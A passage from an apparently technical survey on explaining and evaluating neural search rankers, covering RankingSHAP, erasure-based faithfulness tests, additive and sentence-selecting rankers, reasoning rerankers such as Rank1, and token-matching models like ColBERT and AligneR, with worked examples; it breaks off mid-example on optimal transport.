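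Low overlap doesn't prove that most of the lists are wrong, because they may be based on different comparisons. The words that explain why the article scores higher than a blank page can differ from those that explain why it scores higher than another article that barely made the results. But a display of highlighted words doesn't normally show which comparison was used. A user who sees "college" highlighted may conclude that the ranker treated the query as being about colleges, when the word may only distinguish this article from one other.

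Fernando and colleagues tried to find the best reference by checking how many of LIME's top ten words were among DeepSHAP's top 50. The share ranged from 58% to 89%, and no reference was best for all three rankers. LIME's linear models were over 90% accurate on altered copies of the documents, but LIME is still an approximation, so the comparison shows that the two methods disagree without showing which is right.

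### A hiring model with known biases

Researchers usually don't know the correct explanation of a real ranker. Heuss and colleagues got around this by writing their own ranker for job candidates and building biases into it. The ranker adds up a candidate's experience, skills and grade, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies the sum by 0.1 if the candidate doesn't meet the job requirements, and by 0.7 if the candidate attended a disfavoured university. Graduates of a favoured university are exempt from the requirements.

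One candidate has 0.8 for experience, 0.6 for skills and a grade that converts to 0.87. The total of 2.27 would rank first among the four candidates in that query. Because the degree is from the disfavoured university, the score falls to 1.59 and the candidate comes third. In another query, a candidate with the same record from the favoured university comes first without meeting the requirements.

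Heuss and colleagues compared three methods on five queries. Pointwise SHAP explains each candidate's score separately, and greedy selection picks the two features that do most to reproduce the ranking.

| Candidates in the query | Expected explanation | RankingSHAP | Pointwise SHAP | Greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | Requirements matter most | Found | Found | Missed |
| One from the favoured university | University matters more, requirements less | Found | Found | Found |
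| All meet the requirements | Requirements don't matter | Found | Missed | Found |
| Different grading schemes | University matters more than in the ordinary mix | Found | Missed | Missed |
| One from the disfavoured university | University matters more than in the ordinary mix | Found | Missed | Missed |

Pointwise SHAP failed on the third query because it explains each candidate's score rather than the order of the candidates. Each candidate would score only a tenth as much if it didn't meet the requirements, so the requirements rightly get a large value in an explanation of any single score. But when every candidate meets them, they don't affect the order, just as "merge" didn't affect the order of candidates A and B in the BM25 example. Combining the separate explanations into one may also hide a penalty that applies to a single candidate.

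Heuss and colleagues tested only five handmade queries and worked out the expected answers by reasoning from the ranker's rules. They left out RankLIME because it can't easily handle a category such as a university. RankingSHAP didn't distinguish bias from legitimate use. It gave the university a higher value both when the ranker used it to convert foreign grades, which is legitimate, and when the ranker penalized someone for it. The value indicates which queries to investigate, but a person has to look at the candidates to tell the two cases apart.

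On two standard benchmarks, Heuss and colleagues compared each method's values with reference values they estimated from 65,536 samples. For the three most important of the larger benchmark's 136 features, RankingSHAP's ranks were off by 0.7 places on average, RankLIME's by 13 and pointwise SHAP's by 24. But the reference values follow RankingSHAP's own definition of importance, so the result shows that RankingSHAP computes importance accurately under that definition but doesn't show whether the definition is the right one.

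### Erasure tests

Erasure tests need no reference values. The tester deletes either the rationale or everything else, and observes the score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the two standard measures, which Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020:

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R})$$

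Here $s(x)$ is the score of the full text, $s(x_R)$ that of the rationale alone, and $s(x_{\setminus R})$ that of the text without the rationale. Confusingly, a low sufficiency value is good, because the rationale alone then scores almost the same as the full text. A high comprehensiveness value is also good, because the score then falls when the rationale is removed.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can easily conflict. Suppose candidate B scores 0.86, and a comment and a line of code each show that the function replaces existing values. The line alone scores 0.84, and B without the line scores 0.85. The sufficiency value of 0.02 is very good, but the comprehensiveness value of 0.01 is very poor. Both values are accurate. The line is enough to support the score, but it isn't necessary because the comment serves equally well.

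In *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024) applied the sufficiency idea to whole rankings to test whether more effective rankers are also more explainable. They masked parts of each top-ranked passage to find the sentence that most affected its score. They then had the ranker score each passage on that sentence alone, and calculated tau between the new order and the original. In a second version, they kept six fragments of five words each instead of a sentence. The table gives their results for the top ten on 54 MS MARCO queries, with NDCG as the measure of effectiveness.

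| Ranker | NDCG | Tau, one sentence | Tau, six fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| ColBERT (late interaction) | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| TCT-ColBERT (single vector) | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| MonoT5 (cross-encoder) | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| MonoElectra (cross-encoder) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Effectiveness and explainability were only weakly related. ColBERT and TCT-ColBERT were equally effective but differed widely in tau. When Pandian and colleagues compared effectiveness and tau query by query, the correlation was small for every ranker and negative for MonoT5.

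BM25 is again a useful control because its calculation has no hidden part. It reaches only 0.40, presumably because one sentence often lacks some of the query words found in the full passage. The measure therefore reflects how concentrated a ranker's evidence is, which differs from how well someone can explain the ranker. A ranker that sensibly combined evidence from three sentences would score badly. Pandian and colleagues suggest that sentences beat fragments partly because neural language models favour well-formed text. But BM25 ignores word order, and it fell by 0.10 as well, so broken grammar can't be the whole reason.

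Explanations that match parts of the query to parts of the document need a stricter test. Deleting a line of code can show that the line matters, but not which requirement it satisfies, so the tester has to alter the query too. If a line matches "overwrite existing keys", deleting it should lower the score for the full query but make little difference once that phrase is removed from the query. Kim, Rahimi and Allan proposed perturbation metrics for such alignments in 2022. A survey by Saha and colleagues reports that, in this study, metrics based on substituting text gave more reasonable results than metrics based on deleting it. One likely reason is that deletion leaves fragments such as "merge two dictionaries in place and", which are unlike the queries people normally type.

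### Rerankers built on language models

Erasure is harder to interpret when the ranker is a large language model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that such a model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the input, in which case deleting text changes nothing. For instance, a reranker that identifies a famous article by its title might still score it highly without the relevant paragraph. Altered text may also cause unusual behaviour, such as a refusal.

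In the RankSHAP test, the Llama 2 ranker returned a score for each document, and the explanation came from outside the model. A user can also ask a language model to explain its own choices. Direct tests of this on rerankers are hard to find, but related tasks have been tested. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B answered 200 questions from sets of documents and, for each question, named the document whose removal would change its decision most. The researchers then removed each document in turn and found that the model had named the right one for only 26% of the questions.

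*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. The researchers asked each model which features were important and which changes would reverse its decision. For ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1, the two answers had little in common. Claude 4.6 was more consistent, although consistent answers can both be wrong. Newer models may do better on both tasks, but a reranker's explanation of its own ranking still needs to be tested for faithfulness.

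### Why the criteria disagree

Many tests of faithfulness are in use, but Saha and colleagues report that participants in a 2025 workshop on explainable retrieval generally acknowledged the lack of a definitive evaluation framework. Shanklin and colleagues argue that disagreement over these tests arises because the concept of faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies what an explanation is supposed to mean. Highlighting a sentence could mean that the score depends on it, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the sentence is enough to support the score, which sufficiency tests.

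Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form that specifies the altered inputs, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Some criteria require the attribution values to predict changes in the score. Others require the score to fall when the important features are removed (comprehensiveness), or to stay high when only those features remain (sufficiency). Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a measure of predicted changes can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others.

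Their main example is the letter that a US lender must send to explain why it denied credit. Suppose a model adds 4 points to an applicant's risk score for the combination of a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit, but nothing for either alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points to each half of the combination, so a letter with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either half would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

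The same thing can happen in search if a ranker rewards "in place" only in documents that also merge dictionaries. An author who wants to improve a page needs to know what a single change would do, whereas Shapley values measure shares of responsibility. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that single changes aren't always the better guide. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one has no effect, so testing single changes would identify neither as a cause.

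Their argument is a good reason to distrust any single faithfulness score, but it doesn't explain away every bad result. RankLIME is meant to find weights that reproduce the order of a list, so getting nearly three in ten pairs wrong in BERT's top ten is a failure by its own standard.

Some standards are also too easy to meet. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call an explanation method for classifiers consistent if inputs with the same explanation always get the same prediction. They prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent and LIME is not. SHAP is consistent because its values, plus a constant, add up to the model's output, so the explanation determines the output. But a method that credited the entire output to the first word of every document would be consistent for the same reason.

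### Is every post-hoc explanation a rationalization?

Lobet and Chiaromonte go further than any of these tests, claiming that any post-hoc explanation is "necessarily a rationalization". They point out that most models have no attributions of their own, and that when features are correlated, several explanations can fit a model's behaviour around an input equally well. Even if a model does have its own attributions, a post-hoc method is therefore unlikely to find them.

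As a general statement, this is false. Suppose the score is a constant plus a separate contribution from each feature:

$$s(x)=a+\sum_i c_i(x_i)$$

To compute Shapley values, let an absent feature take a fixed baseline value $b_i$. Adding feature $i$ then changes the score by $c_i(x_i)-c_i(b_i)$, whichever features are already in the coalition. All the differences in Shapley's formula are equal, and their weights add up to 1, so

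$$\phi_i=c_i(x_i)-c_i(b_i)$$

For BM25, the natural baseline is that the word is absent and contributes nothing, so $\phi_i$ is the word's exact contribution. For candidate A, this gives 4.6 for "merge", 3.0 for "dictionaries" and 5.4 for "overwrite", the same numbers that BM25 adds up. The procedure recovers them without using the formula. This works even if the words usually occur together, because the procedure can run the ranker on any combination of them.

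Even with BM25, deleting a word doesn't measure its contribution exactly, because it also shortens the document, which raises the contributions of the other words. If A has 20 words, which is also the average length, and $b$ is 0.75, deleting "merge" lowers the score by about 4.4 instead of 4.6. Replacing "merge" with a meaningless word avoids the problem. The proof also requires the value function to be the score itself. It doesn't apply to NDCG, which isn't a sum of separate contributions from words, so RankSHAP's 0.63 for BM25 doesn't contradict it.

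Lobet and Chiaromonte are right about models whose features interact. The lender's model adds 4 points for a combination, but it never assigns 2 points to a short credit history. Those 2 points come from Shapley's rule for dividing credit among features. Cross-encoders and single-vector retrievers have the same problem with words, because each word can affect how the network processes the others.

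Even here, a post-hoc method can find real parts of the model's calculation, such as the attention heads that van Marken and Petcu located. But when words interact, the model doesn't add up separate contributions, so there are none for a post-hoc method to list.

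## Scores built from separate features, selected passages or written reasoning

Designers can build a ranker that scores by adding up separate feature contributions, reads only selected passages, or writes out its reasoning before scoring. Each design makes one step of the calculation readable but leaves others opaque.

### One curve for each feature

Many search systems describe each document by a list of numbers, such as its BM25 score, its length and how often people click on it, and learn how to combine them. In a generalized additive model, or GAM, each number contributes separately:

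$$s(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, made each $f_j$ a small neural network with one input and one output. The network's weights are as hard to interpret as those of any other, but a plot of its output against its input shows its complete behavior.

Suppose a code search tool uses three features for the dictionary query. The BM25 scores come from the earlier example, and the other numbers are invented.

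| Feature | A: value | A: points | B: value | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 score | 13.0 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Projects that use the snippet | 40 | 0.3 | 900 | 1.2 |
| Lines of code | 12 | 0.4 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Relevance score | | 2.8 | | 3.1 |

B ranks first, and the programmer can see that this is because more projects use it. This explanation is exact, but it doesn't cover overwriting keys, because no feature measures that. If a designer added a cross-encoder's score as a fourth feature, the table would show how many points that score contributed, but not how the cross-encoder computed it.

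The training objective affects how well the curves show each feature's importance. When Zhuang and colleagues trained the model to predict relevance grades, a feature whose curve rose steeply was not necessarily important for the ranking. When they trained it to order documents well, the height of the curves corresponded to the features' importance. NDCG for the top five results also rose from 0.336 to 0.433 on Web30K, a Microsoft dataset with 136 features per document.

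Facts about the search itself, such as the user's region, need different treatment. If the model simply added points for the region, every candidate would get the same number and the order would not change. Zhuang and colleagues therefore use these facts, written $c$ here, to set the weight of each feature:

$$s(c,x)=\sum_j w_j(c)\,f_j(x_j)$$

On logs from the Chrome Web Store, this raised NDCG for the top five results from 0.349 to 0.399. For any one search, the score is still a plain sum, and the weights for each region fit in a chart.

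A GAM can't express interactions. A snippet's popularity may matter a lot if its text matches the query and not at all otherwise, but a sum of separate curves gives popularity the same points in both cases. Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues (2022), in *ILMART*, allow a limited number of interactions. They start from LambdaMART, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and train it in three steps:

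1. They grow trees that each use only one feature.
2. They grow small trees that each use two features, note which pairs the training picks (at most 50), and throw these trees away.
3. They grow new trees that each use one of the chosen pairs, and add them to the first set.

The trees for each feature add up to a curve, and the trees for each pair of features add up to a heat map. The table shows NDCG for the top ten results on three public datasets.

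| Model | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ranking GAM | 0.457 | 0.751 | 0.692 |
| ILMART, single features | 0.471 | 0.772 | 0.724 |
| ILMART with pairs | 0.496 | 0.776 | 0.740 |

Unrestricted LambdaMART, which is opaque, gets close to 0.52 on Web30K, so ILMART with pairs closes about 60% of the gap between the neural GAM and LambdaMART. But it needs 79 curves and 46 heat maps. Anyone can check any one curve or heat map, but a complete explanation of a single score lists up to 125 contributions.

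### One score for each named criterion

The parts of the sum can also be closer to what the user asked. At the telecommunications company Ericsson, engineers file trouble reports about faults, and a search system looks for answers to earlier reports that might solve the new problem. The reports follow a template. Javdan, Krishnamoorthy and Baysal (2025), in *CREST*, use it to train four models, one each for the fault's impact on the system, the conditions under which it occurs, its frequency and the steps to reproduce it. The final score is a weighted sum:

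$$s(q,d)=\sum_{c=1}^{4}\alpha_c\,s_c(q_c,d),\qquad 0\le\alpha_c\le 1$$

Here $q_c$ is the part of the new report that model $c$ reads, and $d$ is an earlier answer. The weights $\alpha_c$ are learned in a separate round of training while the four models stay fixed.

A similar tool for code might score candidates separately on whether they do the task, how they treat existing keys and whether they work in place. Candidate A could then score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and candidate C, which returns a new dictionary, could score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Their totals might be equal, but the programmer could see that they have different faults. Somebody must choose the criteria in advance, which is easier for trouble reports with a template than for free-form queries.

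The criterion scores are also less specific than their names suggest, because each of CREST's four models takes the report's headline and general description as input along with its own field. If an earlier answer closely matches the headline, the "frequency" model can give it a high score even when the two faults occur at quite different rates. The weighted sum is readable, but each score in it comes from an opaque network.

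On 1,000 test reports, CREST achieved a higher MRR than a single model that reads the whole report, with 0.525 against 0.460 for the first-stage search and 0.577 against 0.518 after reranking. Its scores were also better calibrated, meaning they more closely matched the actual chance of a correct result. Reranking takes four times as many model runs. All the test reports had every field filled in, but only about 60% of the reports in the study did.

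The criteria may not be responsible for the gain. When Javdan and colleagues tested the rerankers without a first-stage search, the four models individually had MRRs between 0.404 and 0.447, below the single model's 0.472, but together they reached 0.527. Combining several models often helps even if none specializes, because their errors partly cancel out. Comparing CREST with a combination of four ordinary models, each trained on whole reports, would separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of combining models, but Javdan and colleagues compared it only with a single model.

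### Choosing sentences before scoring them

Another approach is to limit the text used to compute the score. *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand, 2021) presents a method called Select-and-Rank. A selector scores each sentence in a document for the query, and a BERT cross-encoder ranks the document using only the top $k$ sentences, which also serve as the explanation.

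Training the selector is difficult because nobody has marked the right sentences, so the only feedback is whether the final ranking was good. Backpropagation can't use this feedback to train the selector because each sentence is either selected or left out. A tiny change in the selector's scores usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

Leonhardt and colleagues get around this with random noise and a soft copy of the choice. If the selector gives sentence $i$ probability $p_i$, they compute

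$$r_i=\log p_i+g_i,\qquad g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$$

where $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The sentence with the largest $r_i$ wins. This rule, the Gumbel-max trick, picks each sentence with exactly probability $p_i$. The soft copy replaces the winner with a set of weights:

$$v_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/t)}{\sum_j\exp(r_j/t)}$$

The temperature $t$ controls how close the weights are to a hard choice. Suppose the selector can keep one of three lines from candidate B. It gives the function's name a probability of 0.6, the line that overwrites keys 0.3 and a comment 0.1. With noise of 0.1, 1.5 and 0.4, the values of $r_i$ are -0.41, 0.30 and -1.90, so the overwriting line has the highest value in this draw. At a temperature of 1, the soft weights are 0.31, 0.62 and 0.07. To select several sentences, the procedure repeats the soft choice, each time reducing the chances of sentences that already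 have a lot of weight, and adds up the results.

The ranker then scores the selected sentences unchanged. To update the selector, the training procedure computes gradients as if the soft weights had multiplied the ranker's input. If more weight on the overwriting line would have improved the ranking, its probability goes up. This shortcut, called a straight-through estimator, gives only approximate gradients because the model didn't use the soft weights when it scored the sentences. After training, the selector takes the top $k$ without added noise.

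With 20 sentences per document, Select-and-Rank did about as well as a BERT ranker that reads the beginning of each document. Its NDCG for the top 20 results was 0.597 against BERT's 0.581 on web search queries, 0.411 against 0.419 on news articles and 0.303 against 0.313 on a second web collection. On the web search queries, 20 random sentences gave only 0.492, so the selection matters. But 20 sentences make a long explanation, roughly as much text as BERT can read at once. Leonhardt and colleagues found that selecting too few sentences lowers accuracy.

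The selected sentences can expose mistakes. Leonhardt and colleagues added the sentence "THIS IS A BUG" to every relevant document in the training and test data, and the model learned to rely on it. The selector ranked this sentence first in nearly all of those documents, so anyone who looked at the explanations would have noticed the problem. In a fact-checking dataset, one claim was that a commodore ranks above a rear admiral. The selector missed the one useful sentence in the article on rear admirals, and the article was ranked 23rd.

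For candidate A, the programmer might see the line that adds a key only if it is missing. That is the right line to look at, but its selection doesn't show whether it raised or lowered A's score. Leonhardt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain the ranker, which might use only some of the selected sentences. How the selector chooses sentences is hidden too, and its choice may even encode its own relevance prediction.

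Two related models from 2021 train the selector differently. ExPred, by Zijian Zhang, Koustav Rudra and Avishek Anand, learns from rationales that people have marked. Its first network predicts the answer and the rationale together, and a second network makes the final prediction from the rationale alone. IDCM, by Sebastian Hofstätter and colleagues, uses a small, fast model to pick a few passages from a long document, and BERT scores only those. The fast model is trained to imitate BERT's passage scores. IDCM selects passages mainly for speed, but as in ExPred, the selection also shows the user what text the final network received. Neither model shows how that network used the text.

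### Writing out the reasoning first

A language model can state in words what it makes of a document. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Rank1*, trained rerankers on about 386,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Rank1 reads a query and a passage, writes a chain of reasoning and ends with "true" or "false". The relevance score is the probability of "true" at that last step:

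$$s(q,d)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

where $z_{\text{true}}$ and $z_{\text{false}}$ are the network's raw outputs for the two words, given the query, the passage and the reasoning. For candidate A, the programmer might read: "The query asks for existing keys to be overwritten. This function skips keys that are already there, so the answer is false." No other design in this section would put the fault so clearly.

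The written reasoning is only an intermediate step in computing the score. The network still has access to the query and passage, so the score might not depend on the reasoning, and the calculation that produces it is opaque. Weller and colleagues nevertheless describe the reasoning as something users can audit.

Rank1 did well on difficult queries. On NevIR, which tests whether a ranker handles negation, the smallest version got 65% of the pairs right, compared with 43% for RankLLaMA-13B, a larger reranker that doesn't write reasoning. It also scored about twice as high as RankLLaMA on BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that require reasoning. But the two rerankers also differ in their base models and training examples, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

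Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, removed these differences. They trained one set of models on Rank1's data and another on the same data without the reasoning. They also switched off the reasoning in the first set by replacing it with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking". The table gives NDCG for the top ten results on BRIGHT.

| Parameters | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning | Same model, reasoning switched off |
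|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.190 | 0.156 | 0.116 |
| 3 billion | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.234 |
| 7 billion | 0.310 | 0.278 | 0.308 |

Models that never learned to reason did best at every size. Switching the reasoning off hurt the smallest model but helped the largest. On ordinary web search queries, switching it off helped slightly at all three sizes.

Jedidi and colleagues trace the problem to scores that are too extreme. For the query "how to help a jammed finger", one passage compared jammed and broken fingers and mentioned in passing that a splint can treat both. The model's written reasoning described the passage as "somewhat relevant" but ended with the answer "true", and the score was 0.999. The model trained without reasoning gave the passage 0.374. A true-or-false answer is enough to separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and the 7-billion-parameter model did this better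 with reasoning than without. Ranking also requires distinguishing a somewhat relevant passage from one that fully answers the query. In the dictionary example, candidates A and C might both get "false" and a score near 0, even if one is much easier to fix.

Later work has not closed the gap between written reasoning and direct scoring for models that score one document at a time. In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with up to 32 billion parameters. Direct scoring beat training on DeepSeek's reasoning in 20 of 21 comparisons. To improve the reasoning models, they tried rewarding correct verdicts through reinforcement learning, training on graded labels, and having a separate model compute the score from the finished reasoning. Reinforcement learning made the verdicts about as accurate as those of direct scoring, but the rankings were still worse.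 The small reranker in *TFRank* (2025) learned from written reasoning, but forcing it to write out its reasoning when in use lowered its NDCG from 0.183 to 0.095.

Chen and colleagues suggest that text is too coarse to express fine differences in relevance. To test this, they trained a model to give its verdict both before and after its reasoning. On one set of web queries, the first verdict's probabilities gave an NDCG of 0.727, and the second's gave 0.682. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first verdict is already in the model's input when it gives the second, so the model can copy it. Copying would make the second verdict's probabilities extreme regardless of the reasoning.

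Other rerankers compare several documents at once. *ReasonRank* (2025) presents a model that writes one chain of reasoning about a numbered list of passages and then outputs their order, so there are no separate scores to become extreme. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) reports that longer chains don't substantially improve the ranking here either. *QReason* (2026) reports that when such a model works through a long list in batches, much of its reasoning is about the query and hardly changes between batches. That part may help a user check how the model understood the query, but it can't explain why one document ranks above another.

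The jammed finger example indicates that the score depends on the reasoning, which is a separate question from whether the reasoning helps. With the reasoning switched off, the score fell from 0.999 to 0.810. When Jedidi and colleagues had the model reason eight times and averaged the scores, the result was 0.877, about what seven confident yeses and one confident no would give. If that is what happened, a user who saw only one chain of reasoning would not know that another run had produced the opposite answer. Averaging improved the 7-billion-parameter model's NDCG on BRIGHT from 0.278 to 0.307, but took eight times the computation.

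These tests show that the text as a whole affects the score, but not that each stated reason does. The final "so the answer is true" might account for most of the effect. A researcher could check this by changing "skips keys that are already there" to "replaces keys that are already there" in the reasoning about candidate A, leaving out the conclusion, and seeing whether the score rises. For language models in general, *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that written reasoning often fails tests of faithfulness, and warns against treating it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

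Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *Re3Rank*, make the reasoning part of the score's formula. One model reads the query and up to 50 candidates and writes its reasoning. A second model reads all of this, and the score comes from two of its attention heads, without any verdict in words. For each token of the reasoning, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the text up to that point. A candidate's score is the average share that its tokens receive:

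$$s_i=\frac{1}{|H|\,|U|}\sum_{h\in H}\sum_{t\in U}\sum_{j\in c_i}A^{h}_{t,j}$$

Here $H$ is the set of two heads, $U$ the tokens of the reasoning, $c_i$ the tokens of candidate $i$, and $A^{h}_{t,j}$ the attention from token $t$ to token $j$ in head $h$. The version with 4 billion parameters reached an average NDCG of 0.822 on nine benchmarks, 0.031 above the best of 11 other rerankers, some of them eight times its size. So a reranker that writes out its reasoning can rank accurately if its score doesn't have to come from a yes-or-no answer.

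Earlier rerankers of this kind measured attention from the question to the candidates. Yan and colleagues measure it from the reasoning instead, because the reasoning can state facts that the question omits. But since training adjusts both models to improve the ranking, it favours reasoning that directs attention to the right candidates, whether or not it is true.

Because the score is a sum over pairs of tokens, a tool could show the programmer how much the word "overwrite" in the reasoning contributed to B's score through each line of B's code. Those contributions would add up exactly. The tool would not explain the attention weights themselves, because they come from deep inside the network, where each token's representation already includes information from earlier text.

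## Scoring by matching parts of the query to parts of the document

A relevance score can also be a sum of matches, each between one part of the query and one part of the document. The parts may be tokens, sentences, or concepts such as "overwrite existing keys". A network embeds each part, and a fixed rule determines which parts match and how the matches add up. The list of matches is the explanation. The designs differ mainly in the rule, especially in how it handles a requirement in the query that nothing in the document satisfies.

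### The best match for each query token

ColBERT, the late-interaction model that Khattab and Zaharia introduced, finds the most similar document token for each query token and adds up the similarities:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th query token and $d_j$ that of the $j$-th document token. All embeddings have length 1, so each product is a cosine between -1 and 1. The scoring rule has no trained parameters, so training ColBERT changes only the embeddings.

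In the BM25 example, candidate A ranked first because its comment contains "does not overwrite existing keys". Suppose B's comment contains "replace". With invented cosines, ColBERT might produce this table:

| Query token | Best match in A | Cosine | Best match in B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| merge | merge | 0.95 | merge | 0.95 |
| dictionaries | dictionaries | 0.95 | dictionaries | 0.95 |
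| overwrite | overwrite | 0.75 | replace | 0.80 |
| Relevance score | | 2.65 | | 2.70 |

B ranks first here because the words around a token affect its embedding. "Overwrite" after "does not" can get a different embedding from "overwrite" in the query, which lowers the cosine to 0.75. If the embedding didn't reflect the negation and the cosine were 0.95, A would score 2.85 and rank first, as it did with BM25.

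This use of context also makes the table harder to interpret. The numbers add up exactly to the score, but a link between "overwrite" and "replace" may partly reflect the words next to them.

Part of a ColBERT score can come from placeholders rather than words. ColBERT pads short queries to a fixed length with these blank tokens, and the network gives each one an embedding based on the rest of the query. The placeholders count in the sum like other tokens. Khattab and Zaharia meant them to add related words or give important words more weight, and found them essential for accuracy. If the fixed length is 32 and a query fills 12 positions, 20 of the 32 terms in the sum come from placeholders, so a tool that showed only the words' matches could leave out more than half of the score.

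### Fewer matches, with weights

Qian, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Vector Retrieval as Sparse Alignment*, write the scores of several retrieval models in one form:

$$s(q,d)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}A_{ij},\qquad Z=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}$$

$S_{ij}$ is the similarity between query token $i$ and document token $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is that pair's weight, between 0 and 1. A single-vector retriever has only one non-zero entry in $A$, for the pair of embeddings that represent the whole query and the whole document. ColBERT has a single 1 in each row, at the best match. It doesn't divide by $Z$, but this doesn't change the ranking because $Z$ is the same for every document for a given query. COIL, a 2021 model by Luyu Gao and colleagues, also picks the best match in each row but only accepts the same word, so a row can be all zeros.

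In their own model, AligneR, Qian and colleagues split $A$ into two parts:

$$A_{ij}=\tilde A_{ij}\,u^q_i\,u^d_j$$

$\tilde A_{ij}$ is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The weights $u^q_i$ and $u^d_j$, called saliences, measure each token's importance. In the query "what kind of currency is used in new zealand", for example, "kind" doesn't need a match. ColBERT has no such weights, and no single token can add more than 1 to its score.

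Suppose "overwrite" has a weight of 1 in the table above, "merge" and "dictionaries" have 0.5 each, and all the document tokens have 1. A then scores (0.475 + 0.475 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.85, and B scores 0.875. B leads by 0.025, compared with 0.017 for a plain average, because "overwrite", the token that distinguishes the candidates, now has half of the total weight.

AligneR computes the weights from the tokens' embeddings, and nobody has to mark the important tokens. In one experiment, Qian and colleagues required the model to give zero weight to half of the query tokens and 60% of the document tokens. The model learned from the effect on the ranking which tokens to keep. There is some evidence that rankers need only a few tokens. In the 2,000 documents that their version of ColBERT retrieved most often, Qian and colleagues found that only 12.8% of the tokens were ever retrieved by a query.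 Anand and colleagues describe an earlier study by Qiao and colleagues, in which a BERT ranker's score depended on only a few tokens in each document.

AligneR's MRR on MS MARCO fell from 0.388 to 0.373 when the search index kept only a tenth of the document tokens. This pruning affects only the search for candidates. The final scoring uses the embeddings of all tokens, so the tokens kept in the index don't fully explain the final ranking.

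The number of matches per query token is a separate choice, which Qian and colleagues could change after training. The table shows NDCG for the top ten results from one trained model under each of three matching rules.

| Task | Best token only | Best 4 tokens | Best 1.5% of the document's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.288 | 0.183 | 0.481 |
| Touché (arguments) | 0.348 | 0.511 | 0.203 |
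| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.704 | 0.650 | 0.672 |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 0.334 | 0.238 | 0.246 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that questions about a specific fact need few matches, while tasks such as argument retrieval need more because they require a broader understanding of the document. The ArguAna results don't fit this conclusion well, since using the best two tokens instead of one lowered NDCG to 0.244, and using four lowered it further.

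Document length is a more likely explanation. Under the 1.5% rule, a document of 130 tokens gets one match per query token, and one of 200 tokens gets three. The longer document's score averages in weaker matches, so the rule penalizes length. A fixed number of matches penalizes short documents instead, because they have fewer good matches. If this is right, three highlighted matches for a word don't show the user that the ranker needed all three as evidence.

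### Matching everything at the lowest total cost

ColBERT and AligneR match each query token independently, whereas optimal transport chooses all the matches together. Gaspard Monge began the field in 1781 with the problem of pairing two sets of equal size at the lowest cost, and Leonid Kantorovich generalized it in 1942 to moving mass from one distribution to another.

Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020), in *Rationalizing Text Matching*, use it to compare documents sentence by sentence. Suppose one text has $n$ parts and the other has $m$. The cost matrix $C$ contains the cost of matching each pair, for instance 1 minus the cosine. Each part has some mass, $a_i$ in the first text and $b_j$ in the second, and each text's masses add up to 1. The transport plan $P$ specifies how much mass moves between each pair:

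$$\min_{P\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=b_j$$

The score is the minimum total cost, and lower is better. Each pair contributes its cost times the mass moved, so in the ranking tasks the plan explains the score exactly.

The following example uses two requirements from the dictionary query and three lines from candidate B. The costs are invented.

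| Requirement | Function header | Loop over the second dictionary | Line that assigns each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| merge two dictionaries | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| overwrite existing keys | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Each requirement has a mass of 1/2 and each line a mass of 1/3. To find the best plan, compare the two costs for each line. Overwriting costs 0.4 more than merging for the header, 0.2 more for the loop and 0.1 less for the assignment. The overwriting requirement should therefore take all of the assignment line's mass, and get the remaining 1/6 from the loop. Merging gets the rest:

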